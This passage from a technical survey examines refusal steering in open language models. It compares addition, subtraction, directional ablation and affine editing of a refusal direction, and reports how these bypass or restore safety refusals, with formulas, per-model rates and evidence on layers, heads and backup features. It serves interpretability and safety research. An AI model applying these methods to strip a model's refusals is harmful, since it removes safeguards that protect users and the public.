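Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, came closer to separating them, using two harmless behaviours. Pushing one neuron made a Llama model multiply numbers it should have added, and pushing another made a Qwen model answer English prompts in Chinese. When Liu stopped the push partway through the reply, the multiplication persisted in 8% to 33% of cases and the Chinese in 83% to 100%.

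Liu then gave the unsteered Qwen model the opening of a reply in Chinese. The model continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts, compared with none when given its normal opening. The text was therefore enough to sustain the behaviour without any lasting change inside the model. Liu, who also tried pushing the neuron the opposite way, attributes the persistence to the text rather than to a state of the neuron.

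Models may differ in whether they return to refusing once steering stops. When Liu used a single neuron to steer models away from refusal and stopped early, one Llama model went back to refusing, while a Qwen model kept answering.

In reasoning models, steering has much more earlier text to counteract. Yang and colleagues subtracted a refusal vector from a model that had already written a chain of thought leading to a refusal. This reversed 39% of refusals when the reasoning was left in place, 70% when it was deleted, and 94% when the model could write new reasoning under the steering. The original reasoning had evidently helped sustain the refusals.

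The new reasoning could also sustain compliance. When Yang and colleagues turned the steering off but kept the reasoning written under it, the model still answered 48% of the requests. This is a large effect for text alone, but only about half the effect of steering and text together. The figures come from one model tested on 100 harmful prompts.

A reply that opens with a refusal can still turn harmful. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) found that a coding model fine-tuned on harmful examples could produce harmful content even when it had a strong tendency to refuse at the start of a reply.

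A model can also recover from steering without an opposite push. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found this in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, which wasn't about refusal. They steered models off topic, and the models sometimes interrupted themselves with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while the steering was still on. This happened in 3.8% of cases in Llama 3.3 70B and less often in smaller models.

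### Restoring refusal after erasing it

Ablation is harder to reverse than addition or subtraction because it destroys information. In the earlier example, harmful prompts averaged 10 along the refusal direction and harmless ones 2. Subtracting a vector shifts all prompts by the same amount, so adding it back restores their original values. Ablation sets every prompt's component to 0, so adding 10 back gives them all a component of 10. If the model used only this direction to decide whether to refuse, the model would then treat harmful and harmless prompts alike.

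The hybrid method in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* ablates the direction and adds a fixed amount back in one step:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂ + m r̂

Here m is the average component along r̂ on harmful prompts. When the researchers applied this to 128 harmless instructions, the models began to refuse them. Gemma 7B declined to list five books about machine learning because doing so would be "unethical and potentially harmful". Asked why gamification is important in education, it replied that gamification isn't appropriate in that setting.

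But nobody had removed the models' ability to refuse beforehand, so the experiment doesn't test whether refusal can return after ablation.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *COSMIC*. They ablated refusal in three models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and also used two Llama models that other developers had fine-tuned not to refuse. In each of the five, they searched again for a refusal direction rather than putting back the vector they had removed. They then steered toward refusal with affine editing, which measures the push from the harmless average instead of from zero. At a strength of 1, this sets every prompt's component along the refusal direction to the harmful average, much as the forum post did.

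Refusal came back only partly. The rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests fell by 10 to 20%, with little increase in refusals of harmless ones. The small increase is surprising, because the intervention gave harmful and harmless prompts the same component along the direction. The models must have told the prompts apart by some other difference in their activations, which ablating one direction had evidently not erased.

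Stronger pushes didn't fully restore refusal. At strengths of 2 and 3, the ablated Gemma model gave more unsafe answers than it did with no steering. One of the fine-tuned Llama models became safer at a strength of 1, but at 2 it was about as safe as it had been at the start. If refusal increased along a line, a stronger push should have produced more of it. Siu and colleagues suggest that refusal in such models may not follow a straight line, or that the difference in means failed to capture the relevant direction.

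### Refusals caused by an instruction

A model will also refuse harmless requests, such as explaining nuclear fusion, if its prompt tells it to refuse everything. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether steering can undo this kind of refusal in Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. They also asked how many directions are needed to control each kind of refusal.

For safety refusals, they compared 200 harmful requests with harmless ones at the end of the prompt. For general refusals, they took 200 harmless questions, paired each with a reply that refused and a reply that cooperated, and compared the activations at the end of the replies. From each set of differences they built subspaces of 1, 2, 3 and 5 dimensions, using three standard methods (k-means clustering, principal component analysis and singular value decomposition). A subspace contains every combination of the chosen directions.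 To ablate it, they removed the whole part of the activation that lies within it:

x′ = x − Px

Here P is the matrix that projects an activation onto the subspace. With a single direction, this is ordinary directional ablation.

They call a behaviour t-dimensionally steerable if addition and ablation both improve, or at least don't get worse, as the subspace grows to t dimensions, and then gain little from further ones. They tested addition on 50 harmless questions, and ablation on 50 examples of each of four kinds of prompt:

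- harmful requests on their own
- harmful requests with an instruction to refuse harmful requests
- harmful requests with an instruction to refuse everything
- harmless questions with an instruction to refuse everything

One direction was enough to control safety refusals in both models. Adding it induced refusal about as well as the larger subspaces did, and ablating it suppressed refusals of harmful requests, even when the prompt told the model to refuse them. More than one direction had these effects, since all three methods produced an effective direction in Qwen and two of them did in Llama.

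Ablating the same subspaces had little effect when the instruction was to refuse everything. This may be because ablation interferes with recognising harm, which the model has to do when told to refuse harmful requests but not when told to refuse everything.

Even five directions built from general refusals didn't solve the problem. In Llama, results from the k-means subspaces largely levelled off after three dimensions, and ablation remained ineffective on all four kinds of prompt. In Qwen, ablation changed refusals but also made many replies incoherent. Wang and colleagues conclude that general refusal has a much richer structure than safety refusal.

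The comparison doesn't establish this on its own, because the two sets of directions were also taken at different points. The safety directions came from the end of a request, before the model had replied, and the general ones from the end of a finished reply. Shih and colleagues mention recent evidence that activations from just before a behaviour make especially effective steering vectors. So the general directions may have been poor, and better ones might need fewer than five dimensions.

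The instruction also stays in the prompt throughout the reply. Wang and colleagues ablated only in the middle third of the layers, and later layers can still attend to the instruction's tokens. A model might therefore rebuild the refusal after the ablation, much as a reasoning model can draw on the chain of thought it has already written.

*COSMIC* tests whether a refusal direction can be found when a model's replies offer no contrast between refusal and compliance. Siu and colleagues found working refusal directions in six models while a prompt was making them refuse everything, but they removed that prompt before testing the directions, so their result is not a counterexample.

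Their method compares activations instead of replies. For each candidate direction, it checks whether addition makes the activations on harmless prompts resemble those on harmful prompts, and whether ablation does the reverse:

score = cos(a₊, b) + cos(a, b₋)

In this formula, a and b are the average activations on harmless and harmful prompts, a₊ is the harmless average after addition, b₋ is the harmful average after ablation, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The method chooses the candidate with the highest score.

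When the prompt to refuse everything was present only during this selection, the results were mostly close to normal. When it was also present while the researchers computed the candidates, the results varied widely between models. The table gives the rates for ordinary ablation and addition, all measured without that prompt:

| Model | Unsafe answers after ablation: prompt in selection only | Unsafe answers after ablation: prompt in both steps | Harmless requests refused after addition: prompt in selection only | Harmless requests refused after addition: prompt in both steps |
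|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.46 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

In the two Llama models, the difference between harmful and harmless requests remained usable even when the model refused both. In Qwen 2.5 72B, the prompt left a direction that could barely induce refusal. Neither result shows whether ablating the direction would have made a model answer with the instruction still in place. Wang and colleagues kept the instruction in place, and ablation mostly failed to overcome it in their two models.

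## Why is subtracting the vector not the mirror image of adding it?

Adding a refusal vector and subtracting it are opposite arithmetic operations, but they have different side effects because of where prompts start. In the models that Arditi and colleagues studied, most harmless prompts lie near zero along the refusal direction, and harmful ones lie far above it. Subtraction moves harmful prompts to where harmless ones normally are, but it also moves harmless prompts outside the model's normal range of activations. Ablation sets a prompt's position along the direction to zero, so it barely moves harmless prompts if zero corresponds to "no refusal", which is not the case in at least one model.

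### The cost to harmless replies

To measure side effects, Arditi and colleagues collected the unsteered model's replies to harmless instructions. They then calculated how much probability the steered model gave to those same replies, using the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(token)

Here N is the number of tokens, and p(token) is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading everything before it. The loss rises as the steered model becomes less likely to write what the unsteered model wrote. For Llama-3 8B the results were:

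| Intervention | Refusal score on harmful requests | Loss on harmless replies | Typical probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.195 | 82% |
| Directional ablation | 0.01 | 0.213 | 81% |
| Subtraction | 0.01 | 0.441 | 64% |

The last column is e^(−loss), the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Both interventions removed nearly all refusals. Ablation hardly changed the model's harmless replies, but subtraction changed them a lot.

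The other models showed the same pattern. Across all 13, subtraction raised the loss by roughly 0.1 to 0.6, depending on the model, while ablation raised it by less than 0.1 in every one.

A higher loss means that the replies changed, but not necessarily that they got worse. A steered model that gave equally good answers in different words would also have a higher loss.

Ablation did less damage than subtraction, even though it acted at every layer and subtraction at only one. But the way the vectors were chosen favoured ablation. Arditi and colleagues used the KL score to filter out vectors with bad side effects under ablation, and had no such filter for subtraction. Some of the discarded vectors might have shown a smaller gap between the two methods, or none.

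The subtraction may also have been stronger than necessary. Arditi and colleagues subtracted the vector at its full length, and the refusal score of 0.01 is so close to the minimum that we can't tell from it whether the subtraction was just strong enough or much too strong. If a shorter vector would have removed refusal equally well, it would probably have done less damage.

### Two prompts on a line

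Arditi and colleagues explain the difference by where the two kinds of prompt lie along r̂. A simple example shows how this works. Suppose that harmless prompts average 0 along r̂ and harmful prompts average 10, so that r has length 10. The interventions move an average prompt of each kind as follows:

| Intervention | Harmless prompt, starting at 0 | Harmful prompt, starting at 10 |
|---|---|---|
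| Addition | 10 | 20 |
| Subtraction | −10 | 0 |
| Directional ablation | 0 | 0 |

Subtraction and ablation remove refusal equally well because both move the harmful prompt to 0, the normal position of a harmless one. They differ only on the harmless prompt, which ablation leaves at 0 and subtraction moves to −10, as far below the harmless average as harmful prompts are above it. The later layers were not trained on activations there, so their output becomes less predictable.

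Real prompts are spread around these averages. A harmless question about how to kill a computer process might lie at 3, because it resembles a harmful request. Subtraction moves it to −7 and ablation moves it to 0.

Subtracting only half of r moves the harmful prompt to 5 and the harmless one to −5. The harmless prompt then moves half as far as it would if all of r were subtracted, but the harmful one stops midway between the two averages, where the model may still refuse.

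Because harmless prompts lie near zero, it also makes little difference whether a researcher induces refusal by setting a prompt's component to a value or by adding that value to it. When the component starts at 0, setting it to 10 and adding 10 give the same result. Arditi and colleagues found that the two methods worked about equally well. They also say that the position of the harmless prompts led them to try ablation.

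### The overshoot that a refusal rate can't show

Adding the vector also overshoots. It moves the harmless prompt to 10, as intended, but it moves the harmful prompt to 20, which is 10 above the average for harmful prompts. Subtraction likewise leaves the harmless prompt 10 below the average for harmless ones. On the line, the two interventions are mirror images, except that addition overshoots on harmful prompts and subtraction on harmless ones.

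Experiments that add the vector usually miss this overshoot because they count refusals. The model already refuses nearly all harmful requests without steering, and a prompt at 20 counts as one refusal, just as a prompt at 10 does. The count would stay the same even if the push changed the refusal's wording or made it cite the wrong reason. Only a push strong enough to turn the refusal into gibberish would be likely to lower the count.

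A fairer comparison would apply the same loss measure to both interventions. Arditi and colleagues measured the loss on harmless replies while subtracting r, and researchers could likewise measure the loss on the unsteered model's refusals of harmful requests while adding r. If the loss rose by a similar amount, most of the asymmetry would come from which prompts people check. If it rose much less, then moving activations far above the harmful average would disrupt the model less than moving them far below the harmless average.

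Even if adding and subtracting the vector did equal damage, it would matter more under subtraction. Adding the vector produces refusals, which are short and formulaic, and few users would mind if they were worded differently. Subtracting it also affects replies to harmless requests, which make up most of what people ask. These replies are long and varied, so a small change in every token's probabilities can add up.

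### Where is zero?

Ablation does little damage in this example because harmless prompts happen to average 0. In *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, Thomas Marshall, Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose argue that nothing guarantees this, because most behaviours in a network are normally present to some degree and typical activations often lie far from the origin, the point where every component is zero.

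A prompt's position along r̂ can include much more than refusal. All prompts in a chat template share some content, such as the marker tokens, and this may give their activations a common component along r̂. Any such component appears in both the harmful mean and the harmless mean, so subtracting one from the other to get r cancels it. But it is still part of each activation's component along r̂, so ablation removes it together with whatever is specific to harmful requests.

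Suppose this shared component is 4. Harmless prompts now average 4 and harmful ones average 14. The vector r still has length 10, and adding or subtracting it works as before, except that every position is 4 higher. But ablation moves both kinds of prompt to 0, which is 4 below the harmless average.

Ablation's error of 4 may do little harm, since subtraction moves harmless prompts by 10. But if the averages were 40 and 50, ablation would move harmless prompts by 40, while subtraction would still move them by 10. In general, ablation moves the average harmless prompt by |ν · r̂|, where ν is the harmless mean, and subtraction moves it by the length of r. Ablation therefore moves harmless prompts less than subtraction does only when the harmless mean is closer to the origin than to the harmful mean along r̂.

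Ablation could even have the opposite of its intended effect. If harmless prompts averaged −10 and harmful ones averaged 0, ablation would leave the harmful average unchanged and move the harmless prompts to 0 as well.

### Affine concept editing

Marshall and colleagues propose affine concept editing, a method that doesn't depend on the origin. If the amount of refusal in an activation were a linear function of the activation's position, it would have to be zero at the origin. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, so it allows the zero point to be anywhere.

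Their derivation starts by choosing a reference activation x₀ with a known level of refusal, and measuring every other activation from there. The amount of refusal in an activation x, in units of the length of r, is then:

a(x) = (x − x₀) · r / |r|²

To set this amount to zero and leave everything else alone, they remove the component of x along r̂ and put back the component of x₀:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂ + (x₀ · r̂) r̂

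To set it to some other level α, they also add αr:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂ + (x₀ · r̂) r̂ + αr

This leaves two things to decide, the reference point and the length of r. Marshall and colleagues fix both by specifying what the ends of the scale should mean. At α = 0, the steered activations should have the same average as activations on prompts that the model answers. At α = 1, they should have the same average as activations on prompts that it refuses. With ν and μ as the averages on harmless and harmful prompts, the first condition gives:

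x₀ · r̂ = ν · r̂

The second condition gives:

ν · r̂ + |r| = μ · r̂

The length of r must therefore be the distance between the two averages, which means that r is exactly μ − ν, the ordinary difference-in-means vector. Putting both results into the formula gives:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂ + (ν · r̂) r̂ + α(μ − ν)

Directional ablation is a special case of this formula, with α = 0 and harmless prompts that average zero along r̂. With averages of 4 and 14, the methods compare as follows:

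| Intervention | Harmless prompt, starting at 4 | Harmful prompt, starting at 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 14 | 24 |
| Subtraction | −6 | 4 |
| Directional ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Affine editing, α = 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Affine editing, α = 1 | 14 | 14 |

Affine editing is the only method here that never moves an average prompt outside the range from 4 to 14.

The setting α = 1 does the same thing as the hybrid method in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. Marshall and colleagues instead describe that method as ablating the component and then adding r, which would move both prompts to 10 instead of 14. The two descriptions agree only when the average component for harmless prompts is zero, as it roughly was in the models Arditi and colleagues tested.

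The harmful and harmless averages differ only along r, so affine editing makes them identical by giving them the same position along r̂. A linear classifier can then no longer separate the two groups at that layer. Directional ablation removes the same information, but it isn't guaranteed to leave the activations at a meaningful position.

### Results on ten models

Marshall and colleagues judge a steering method by whether it is "standardized", meaning that the setting determines the behaviour whatever the prompt. For refusal, a setting of 1 should make the model refuse everything, and a setting of 0 should make it answer everything.

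Plain addition fails this test because a setting of 0 means no steering. In one example, Llama 3 8B received two prompts, one asking for things to consider in a career change and the other asking for a network of hijacked computers. With plain addition, the model answered only the career question at 0 and refused both prompts at 1. With affine editing, it answered both at 0 and refused both at 1, saying it couldn't give personal advice in response to the career question.

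Such complete control isn't always desirable. Marshall and colleagues note that an unstandardized method may be better for someone who only wants to make a model somewhat more likely to refuse. A developer trying to reduce over-refusal would want the model to keep distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, but affine editing removes much of the information it could use to do so.

They tested ten open models, including Llama 3 70B, on harmful prompts from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. They edited the activations of every token at one layer near the middle of the network and varied α. Another copy of Llama 3 70B judged whether each reply was a refusal. A perfectly standardized method would produce the same refusal rate for harmful and harmless prompts at every value of α. Affine editing brought the two rates closer together than plain addition did, even in models where no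 method fully controlled refusal.

The clearest case against plain ablation is Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network, which carries a running summary from one token to the next instead of attending to all the earlier tokens as a transformer does. When Marshall and colleagues ablated the refusal direction, the model produced a string of unrelated numbers, symbols and fragments of words. With affine editing at α = 0, it wrote a coherent reply to the same request. They examined the activations and found that ablation was a much stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2, as expected if its activations lie far from the origin along r̂.

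This shows that ablation can fail even when a direction carries refusal. If ablating a direction produces nonsense, the direction might be irrelevant to refusal, or it might be the right direction but with a baseline other than zero. A simple way to distinguish the two is to set the component along that direction to its average on harmless prompts instead of to zero.

The evidence is narrower than the general argument because the nonsense comes from one model, which isn't a transformer. It doesn't show how often plain ablation fails in transformers, which most refusal research uses. Arditi and colleagues had no such trouble in 13 transformers, though their filter would have discarded any vector that caused it. Marshall and colleagues chose the layer by looking at the results, and found that a poor choice led either to no effect or to nonsense. They also report refusal rates and sample replies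 rather than the loss on harmless replies, so we can't directly compare the side effects of affine editing with those Arditi and colleagues measured for ablation and subtraction.

Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that control was still imperfect and worked best with α slightly below 0 or slightly above 1. In Llama 3 8B, the two refusal rates nearly coincided only when α reached about −0.5 or 1.5. In the example, that means moving prompts to −1 to stop refusals and to 19 to ensure them, rather than to the averages of 4 and 14. Moving a harmful prompt to the average harmless position wasn't enough to make the model treat it as harmless.

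They suggest that the vectors might be flawed, or that editing along one direction might not erase all the relevant information. They also tried LEACE, a more sophisticated way to erase a concept from activations, but in preliminary experiments it didn't help and often made control worse. A third possibility is that the later layers detect the harmful request from differences in other directions, and the extra half unit compensates for this.

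### Erasing and reflecting

The zero point can sensibly go in more than one place. Marshall and colleagues put it at the harmless average, where the model answers. Cyberey and Evans put it where their models refused about half the time. If that point lies midway between the averages of 4 and 14, it is 9. "Removing" refusal could then mean moving a harmful prompt to 0, 4 or 9, and we have no reason to expect the same result from all three.

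A comparison from June 2026 shows how much this choice might matter. Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *Refusal Beyond a Single Direction*, tested the difference-in-means vector against an older technique called iterative nullspace projection on five open chat models. *Null It Out* (2020) had introduced the technique as a way to remove protected attributes, such as gender, from the vectors that represent words and texts. It has three steps:

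1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the vectors.
2. Remove the part of each vector that the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat for a chosen number of rounds.

Each round finds another direction that carries information about the attribute. Together these directions span a subspace, which the final projection removes all at once. For refusal, the classifiers learn to separate activations on harmful prompts from those on harmless ones.

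Rocchetti and Ferrara used the resulting subspace in two ways. Nullspace projection erases an activation's component in the subspace. Counterfactual flipping moves the activation to the opposite side, so that a harmful prompt ends up where the harmless ones are. In one dimension, with the boundary between the groups at position c, the simplest versions of these operations move a prompt at position p as follows:

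erasing: p′ = c

reflecting: p′ = 2c − p

If harmless prompts average 4 and harmful prompts average 14, with a boundary at 9, erasing moves both to 9. Reflecting moves a harmful prompt from 14 to 4 and loses no information, because repeating it returns every prompt to where it started. But it would also move a harmless prompt from 4 to 14, so a researcher who wanted only to remove refusal would have to restrict reflection to prompts on the harmful side.

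Counterfactual flipping suppressed refusal about as well as directional ablation of the difference-in-means vector, while nullspace projection was consistently weaker. Rocchetti and Ferrara found that nullspace projection gathered the activations between the harmful and harmless clusters, whereas counterfactual flipping moved them into the opposite cluster.

So erasing the component didn't produce activations like those of harmless prompts, although erasing the difference-in-means component had roughly done so for Arditi and colleagues. How the directions are found may explain this. A linear classifier with no constant term sorts prompts by sign, harmful positive and harmless negative, so zero has to lie between the two groups. With a difference in means, zero may lie between the groups, at one of them or far from both.

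Rocchetti and Ferrara suggest that models encode the absence of a concept differently from its opposite. If so, an activation with no component along the refusal directions does not represent "this request is harmless", which needs its own component. They present this as a question for future work and describe their comparison as preliminary in the paper's subtitle.

A simpler explanation is that refusal depends on how far along the line a prompt lies. A prompt moved from 14 to 9 is only halfway to the harmless average of 4, so the model would still refuse some of the time. Cyberey and Evans found that refusal rose gradually as they moved prompts along their vector, and they found half-refusals at their neutral point. Both findings fit this explanation, and neither requires the model to encode absence separately. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could move harmful prompts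 to a series of positions between the clusters. A steady fall in refusal would support the simpler explanation, while a distinct kind of reply near the middle would support Rocchetti and Ferrara's.

They also found that using only the subspace's leading directions kept most of the reduction in refusal, while perplexity stayed close to its normal level. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the two rise together.) Choosing how many directions to use is therefore another way to trade the strength of an intervention against its side effects.

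Earlier work on gender bias gives reason to be wary of the later directions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection with a single projection along a difference in means. The single projection prevented linear classifiers from recovering gender about as well. The 35 rounds scored better on some tests of word similarity and bias, but random projections, applied after either the single projection or the first eight rounds, produced similar improvements. The paper concludes that these gains were a side effect of reducing the number of dimensions. In a refusal experiment, the same control would show whether the later directions carry any information about refusal or whether deleting as many random directions would have the same effect.

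## At which layers and through which components does the vector act?

A refusal vector has most of its effect from the middle layers of the network onward. Attention carries it forward from token to token, and much of the computation that turns it into a refusal happens in the MLPs. Researchers usually add the vector at one layer but ablate it at all of them, which makes removing refusal look harder than inducing it. Removing refusal by ablating individual components often is harder, because other components can perform the same function, but the evidence is mixed on whether this is also true of ablating the direction itself.

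### One layer or all of them

An added vector stays in the residual stream unless a later layer removes it, but ablating a direction at one layer lasts only until a later layer writes along it again.

Suppose that a harmful prompt reaches 10 along r̂ by the middle of the network, and that two later layers each add another 3 because they respond to other signs of harm in the activation. A harmless prompt stays at 0 throughout. The interventions then have these effects:

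| Prompt and intervention | After the middle layer | One layer later | Two layers later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no steering | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| Harmless, addition at the middle layer | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Harmful, ablation at the middle layer | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Harmful, subtraction at the middle layer | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Harmful, ablation at every layer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtraction at one layer has the same weakness as ablation at one layer, but a researcher can make up for it by subtracting more, whereas ablation has no adjustable amount. Subtracting 16 instead of 10 would leave the prompt at 0 by the end.

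This rewriting seems to matter less in practice than the example suggests. Arditi and colleagues removed nearly all of Llama-3 8B's refusals by subtracting the vector at a single layer, though this disturbed harmless replies more than ablation did.

Arditi later reported that ablating the direction in just four middle layers of Qwen 1.8B worked about as well as ablating it in every layer. Starting the ablation earlier added little, and starting it after those four layers had little effect. This suggests that the model reads the direction within a narrow band of layers, and that anything later layers write back comes too late to cause a refusal. The band may be wider in other models. Someone who tried this on other Qwen models saw little effect from ablating one to three layers, and needed seven or more to match ablating every layer.

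Whether to intervene at one layer or at all layers is largely a choice of experimental design. Ablating the direction everywhere makes the result easier to interpret, because the model then can't represent the direction at any point. Removing refusal this way doesn't show that it requires intervening at every layer.

Arditi has also suggested a reason to prefer ablation that is unrelated to layers. Some features, including refusal, seem to be either on or off. Adding the vector turns such a feature on, and ablation is a more natural way to turn it off than negative steering. A refusal rate can rise gradually even if every reply either refuses or doesn't, so the gradual rise that Cyberey and Evans measured doesn't necessarily contradict this.

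### Six attention heads

*Refusal mechanisms* (Arditi and Obeso, 2023) was the earliest attempt to trace refusal to particular components. It studied the attention heads of Llama 2 7B Chat. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, each copying information from some of the earlier tokens. Arditi and Obeso found a clear difference between inducing refusal and removing it.

Their prompts all asked how to make something. In 16 of them the object was harmful, such as a bomb, and in 16 it was harmless, such as a pie. They measured refusal by how much higher the model scored "Sorry" than "Sure" as the next token. They then used activation patching, copying activations from a harmful run into a harmless one, to find where this increased the difference.

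Two of these places were unsurprising. Copying early activations at the object's position changed the request from one about a pie to one about a bomb, and copying late activations at the last token replaced the model's output. The third was a bracket in the marker that closes the user's turn, in the early and middle layers. When Arditi and Obeso copied the activation there, the model refused to explain how to make a pie. The refusal still mentioned pies, so the patch had changed the model's response without changing the subject of the request.

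At that token, six heads contributed most to the effect. Patching only these six gave an ambiguous reply, in which the model offered to help with a pie but said it wouldn't provide a recipe that involved drugs or underage labour. Doubling their contribution produced an explicit refusal, followed by tips for making pies.

Arditi and Obeso ran the reverse experiment on harmful prompts, replacing the six heads' outputs with those from a harmless prompt and, separately, ablating the heads. The model still refused strongly both times. Arditi concluded that the six heads are sufficient to induce refusal but not necessary for it, because other pathways can trigger it too.

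Yet a vector computed from the same six heads could both cause and prevent refusal. Arditi and Obeso took the mean difference between each head's outputs on harmful and harmless prompts, then averaged the six differences. Adding this vector made the model refuse to explain how to make a smoothie, and subtracting it made the model comply with a harmful request.

Subtracting the vector may have worked where ablating the heads failed because subtraction acts on the residual stream. It can offset what other components have written along the same direction, whereas ablating six heads removes only their own contribution. Arditi and Obeso also subtracted the vector at six consecutive layers, which may have removed more than the heads had added. They illustrated these results with sample replies and gave no refusal rates, so the comparison is only suggestive.

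Other heads may be more necessary for refusal. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) reports that patching out refusal heads significantly increased the success of harmful requests. But the experiment also raised the relative contribution of the remaining heads, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came from losing the refusal heads alone.

Some attention heads work against refusal. In reasoning models, *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found a small fraction of heads whose contributions have a strong negative correlation with refusal. Whether such a model refuses may therefore depend on the balance between heads that promote refusal and heads that suppress it, which a researcher could shift by intervening on either group.

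### From detecting harm to writing a refusal

Studies from 2026 suggest that some components detect harm and others produce the refusal. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) used pairs of prompts that differ by a single word to find heads that attend to the harmful word. It then found a second group of heads that write a refusal signal into the residual stream while the model generates its reply.

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) found a similar sequence in three models with up to 8 billion parameters. A gate in the intermediate layers triggers refusal, and heads spread over later layers amplify the signal. In all three models, disabling the gate suppressed most of the later-head contributions that Frank tested. Even so, Frank describes the gate as a trigger rather than a self-contained refusal mechanism.

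MLPs also contribute to refusal. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compared 18 models before and after post-training (the fine-tuning stage). Before post-training, attention already gave a stronger signal than the MLPs that a prompt was harmful, especially in early layers. After post-training, the MLPs contributed most of the signal that moved the model toward refusing harmful prompts specifically. Intervening on attention changed this refusal signal, but restoring the original outputs of later MLPs undid much of the change. Attention therefore seems to affect refusal largely through later MLPs.

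The content of the features also changes with depth. In Gemma 2 9B, *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found features for recognising content in an early layer and features for the language of refusal, such as apologies and safety warnings, in a late one. Ablating part of the refusal direction in the late layer reduced formal refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 75%. Another 15% of replies deflected the request by changing the topic or framing, and the other 10% neither refused formally nor deflected. Checking replies against a list of stock refusal phrases could count both groups as non-refusals.

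A vector added near the middle of the network therefore takes effect after much of the detection has happened and before most of the refusal has been written, so it can substitute for the signal that detection would normally supply.

### Features that stay dormant until others are gone

If a model has backup routes to refusal, removing refusal should be harder than inducing it, because a researcher has to block every route.

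Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, 2025) looked for such reserves in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features that researchers can inspect individually. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they started with the features closest to the refusal direction and discarded those that had little effect on how the reply began. This left 2,538 different features in Gemma and 110 in Llama. Ablating them bypassed refusal on 33% of the prompts in Gemma and 70% in Llama.

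Many of these features, 1,656 in Gemma and 77 in Llama, weren't active on the prompts for which they seemed to matter. Ablating an inactive feature ought to do nothing, so Prakash and colleagues ablated only the active ones. The number of prompts that got past refusal fell from about 280 to 103 in Gemma, and from about 600 to 372 in Llama.

Their explanation is that ablating the active features switches on some of the silent ones, which restore the refusal. They call these "hydra" features, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

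Ablating the active set in Llama switched on 74% of the silent features at tokens belonging to the chat template. About 97% of those switched on at the first token, which marks the beginning of the text. The user's request comes later and can't affect the activation there, so these features must be responding to the ablation itself. They may still help sustain refusal, since every later token can attend to the first one, but they can't be a second detector of harm.

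Prakash and colleagues also tested whether raising the silent features at the first token of harmless requests could induce refusal. In Gemma, a small increase made the model describe meditation as potentially harmful, and a larger one made it call meditation illegal and refuse to answer. Llama's output became garbled and repeated the word "no", which is at best a hint of refusal.

As a control, they ablated equal numbers of randomly chosen active features. This bypassed refusal on no prompts in Llama and five in Gemma, so the selected features matter as a group. A closer control for the dormant features would be to ablate the active set together with randomly chosen inactive features.

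A rival account says that apparent backups were working all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four chat models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in these neurons and measured how much later components contributed to the verdict. They found that the contribution E followed a straight line:

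E(λ) = b + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal, which is 1 in normal operation, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it takes the value for the opposite verdict. The constant b is the component's contribution at λ = 0, and γ is the slope. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at two others with a median error of 9% of each component's range. The contribution of a backup that switches on only after the signal is lost would stay flat at first and then rise.

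Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 components and found a slope reliably different from zero in 68. The slope was negative in 52 of these, which they call counterweights. A counterweight normally pushes against the signal, so removing the signal also weakens the push. The verdict then changes less than it otherwise would, which looks like self-repair.

A dormant backup would make refusal harder to remove but no harder to induce, whereas a counterweight would partly offset steering in either direction, because its response changes linearly with the signal in both directions. The dormant features in Gemma and Llama could fit either account. A sparse autoencoder sets weak features to exactly zero, so a feature whose underlying signal rises steadily can appear to switch on suddenly. Measuring these features at several strengths of ablation, as Ahmad and colleagues did for verdicts, would help distinguish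 the two accounts.

Compensation is a bigger problem when ablating particular heads or features than when ablating the whole direction, because ablating r̂ at every layer also erases anything that backup components write along it. This ablation removed most refusals in all 13 models that Arditi and colleagues tested, so any backups in those models must either write mainly along the same direction or be too weak to cause many refusals by themselves.

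### Following the vector through a whole reply

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Stephen Cheng, Sarah Wiegreffe and Dinesh Manocha, April 2026) gives the most detailed account of where a refusal vector acts. It traces the vector's effects in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. Adding a difference-in-means vector at one layer near the middle made the models refuse 97 to 100% of harmless requests. Subtracting it at the same layer made them give unsafe answers to 80 to 85% of harmful ones.

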